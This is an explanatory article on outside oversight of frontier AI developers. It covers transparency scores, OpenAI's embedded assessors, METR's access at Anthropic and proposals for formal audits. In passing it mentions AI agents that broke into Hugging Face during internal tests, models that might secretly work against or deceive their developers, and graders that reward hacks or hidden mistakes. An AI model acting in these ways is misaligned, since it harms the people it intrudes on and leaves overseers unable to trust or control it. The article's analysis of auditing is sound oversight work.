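Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, and publishes the rule for earning each point. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

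The first 20 indicators concern data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, gives OpenAI one point out of 20 for these, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI also said that it used public data and data from partners, users, and human trainers, but the scorers found this too vague to earn the point for how it acquires data.

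Companies could have earned many of the missing points by disclosing very little. A company can earn the point for data size with a number rounded to one significant figure, such as 3 trillion tokens. It can earn another by describing what it pays for licensed data, or by stating that its contracts forbid it to say.

Three of the indicators cover the people who produce data: who supplies it, what instructions they receive, and how they are paid and protected. A company can earn the third point by admitting that it does not know the working conditions. OpenAI scored zero on all three. Much of what the public knows about its contractors, including those who read users' conversations, comes from leaked documents and interviews.

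The index measures only disclosure. A company that describes badly chosen data scores as well as one that describes good data, and a published token count earns a point even though readers cannot recount the tokens. One indicator, which covers whether a financially independent third party has direct access to the data, comes closer to verification, but OpenAI named no such party.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

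Outside testers have usually seen a model only briefly, near the end of its development. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) reports, for example, that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, and that METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

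In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its principles for such work ten days later, including time to fix any problems before the findings are published.

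OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said they would also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The four have different tasks:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
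|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, records of reinforcement learning, flagged behaviour | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings |
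| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety cases | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo has records of the attempts, the available reasoning and the rewards, and can put its own questions to intermediate checkpoints. Apollo could use this access to look for the kinds of faults described earlier, such as a hack that earned a high score, and to check whether the model had become more willing to deceive between two checkpoints. The public summaries that the law requires would not help with either task.

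Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the team had six people for four months. If they did nothing but read attempts at five minutes each, they could read about 49,000. In a random sample of that size, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one attempt in 16,000. But reading 49,000 attempts from one run would not reveal a fault that occurred only in another, so which runs Apollo is allowed to see matters more than how many attempts it can read.

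Software can read more than people can, but outsiders have had trouble using it too. METR and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

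### What the assessors may say

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data just because the data were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo may publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can have supporting evidence removed. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to judge the evidence.

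Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because it shows readers that information is missing, even though they can't tell what it is.

Transluce has published the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI had to approve each Transluce staff member involved, and they have six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access, and will report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI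 Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

The rule about internal models leaves a serious gap in what the public can verify. A model can do harm before it is released, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during tests inside the company. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well for released models but badly for an internal one, the committee will find out but the public won't.

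### How far this falls short of the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo is allowed to talk to staff on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance.

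Employees can tell an assessor where to look. A small team can hardly search all of a company's training for a fault that nobody has described, but an engineer who remembers a strange grader could save the team months of reading. She may be less willing to mention the grader if a company representative has to join the conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz calls the four projects worthwhile and the partners credible, but says the projects do not meet Altman's pledge and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who asked his colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access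 when Altman had promised so much more.

Apollo itself joined the disagreement in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen said assessors have the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

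Both accounts can be true, because the largest run is still one run. This limits how well Apollo can test the claims it is supposed to test, one of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. A counterexample from one run could refute this claim for OpenAI's models in general, but finding no counterexample could support it only for that run. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would still be informative if Apollo can explain why.

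### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced that METR could publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material.

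These terms apply only to some evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. In the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. The third, so far used by METR, adds employee-like access.

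As described, METR's access could be enough to find a fault like the one that let graders read Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought. That fault was in the training environments, not in the architecture, which METR is not allowed to see. But Anthropic chose the evaluator and wrote the exclusions, and the public will depend on METR to say whether the access works that way in practice.

### The case for formal audits

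A company can withdraw or narrow an arrangement it offers voluntarily. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to financial auditing. Independent experts would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and would compare developers' practices with the developers' own policies, the law and industry standards.

The proposal covers the whole company instead of single models, because a model can pass every test while the company stores its parameters carelessly or ignores the results when deciding whether to release it. Auditors would see training processes, governance records and how the company allocates computing power, and they would interview staff. They would choose their own measures. A finding would expire when the facts behind it changed, so a clean report on one training run would not carry over to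 the next.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend that all frontier developers start there. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now, so even a developer that accepted the whole proposal could not yet prove that it was hiding nothing.

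People at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from such a system, helped write the paper. But the paper also proposes limits on auditors: disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor, and a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics of private auditors point to conflicts of interest in accounting and think only government regulation would be enough. METR avoids one such conflict by taking no money from AI companies.

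### Secrets and cost

The companies' main objection is that outside reviewers could leak trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish for this reason. The fear is reasonable because a description of a training method could help a competitor or an attacker. But outsiders may need the same description to judge a risk. If a new grader makes a model better at programming but also rewards it for hiding mistakes, an auditor can hardly explain the problem without revealing something about the grader.

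Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. A few members of an audit team could go to the company's premises to read the most sensitive material, and the full report could go to the board or a regulator while the public gets a shorter version. This protects secrets from competitors, but the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest AI-written summaries for material too sensitive to share, but these would bring back the problem that METR and Greenblatt had with their agents.

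Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That is about $200 million a year each, which is what Mercor pays its contractors in 50 days. Smaller developers could not afford this much, and qualified auditors are scarce. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees also has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.
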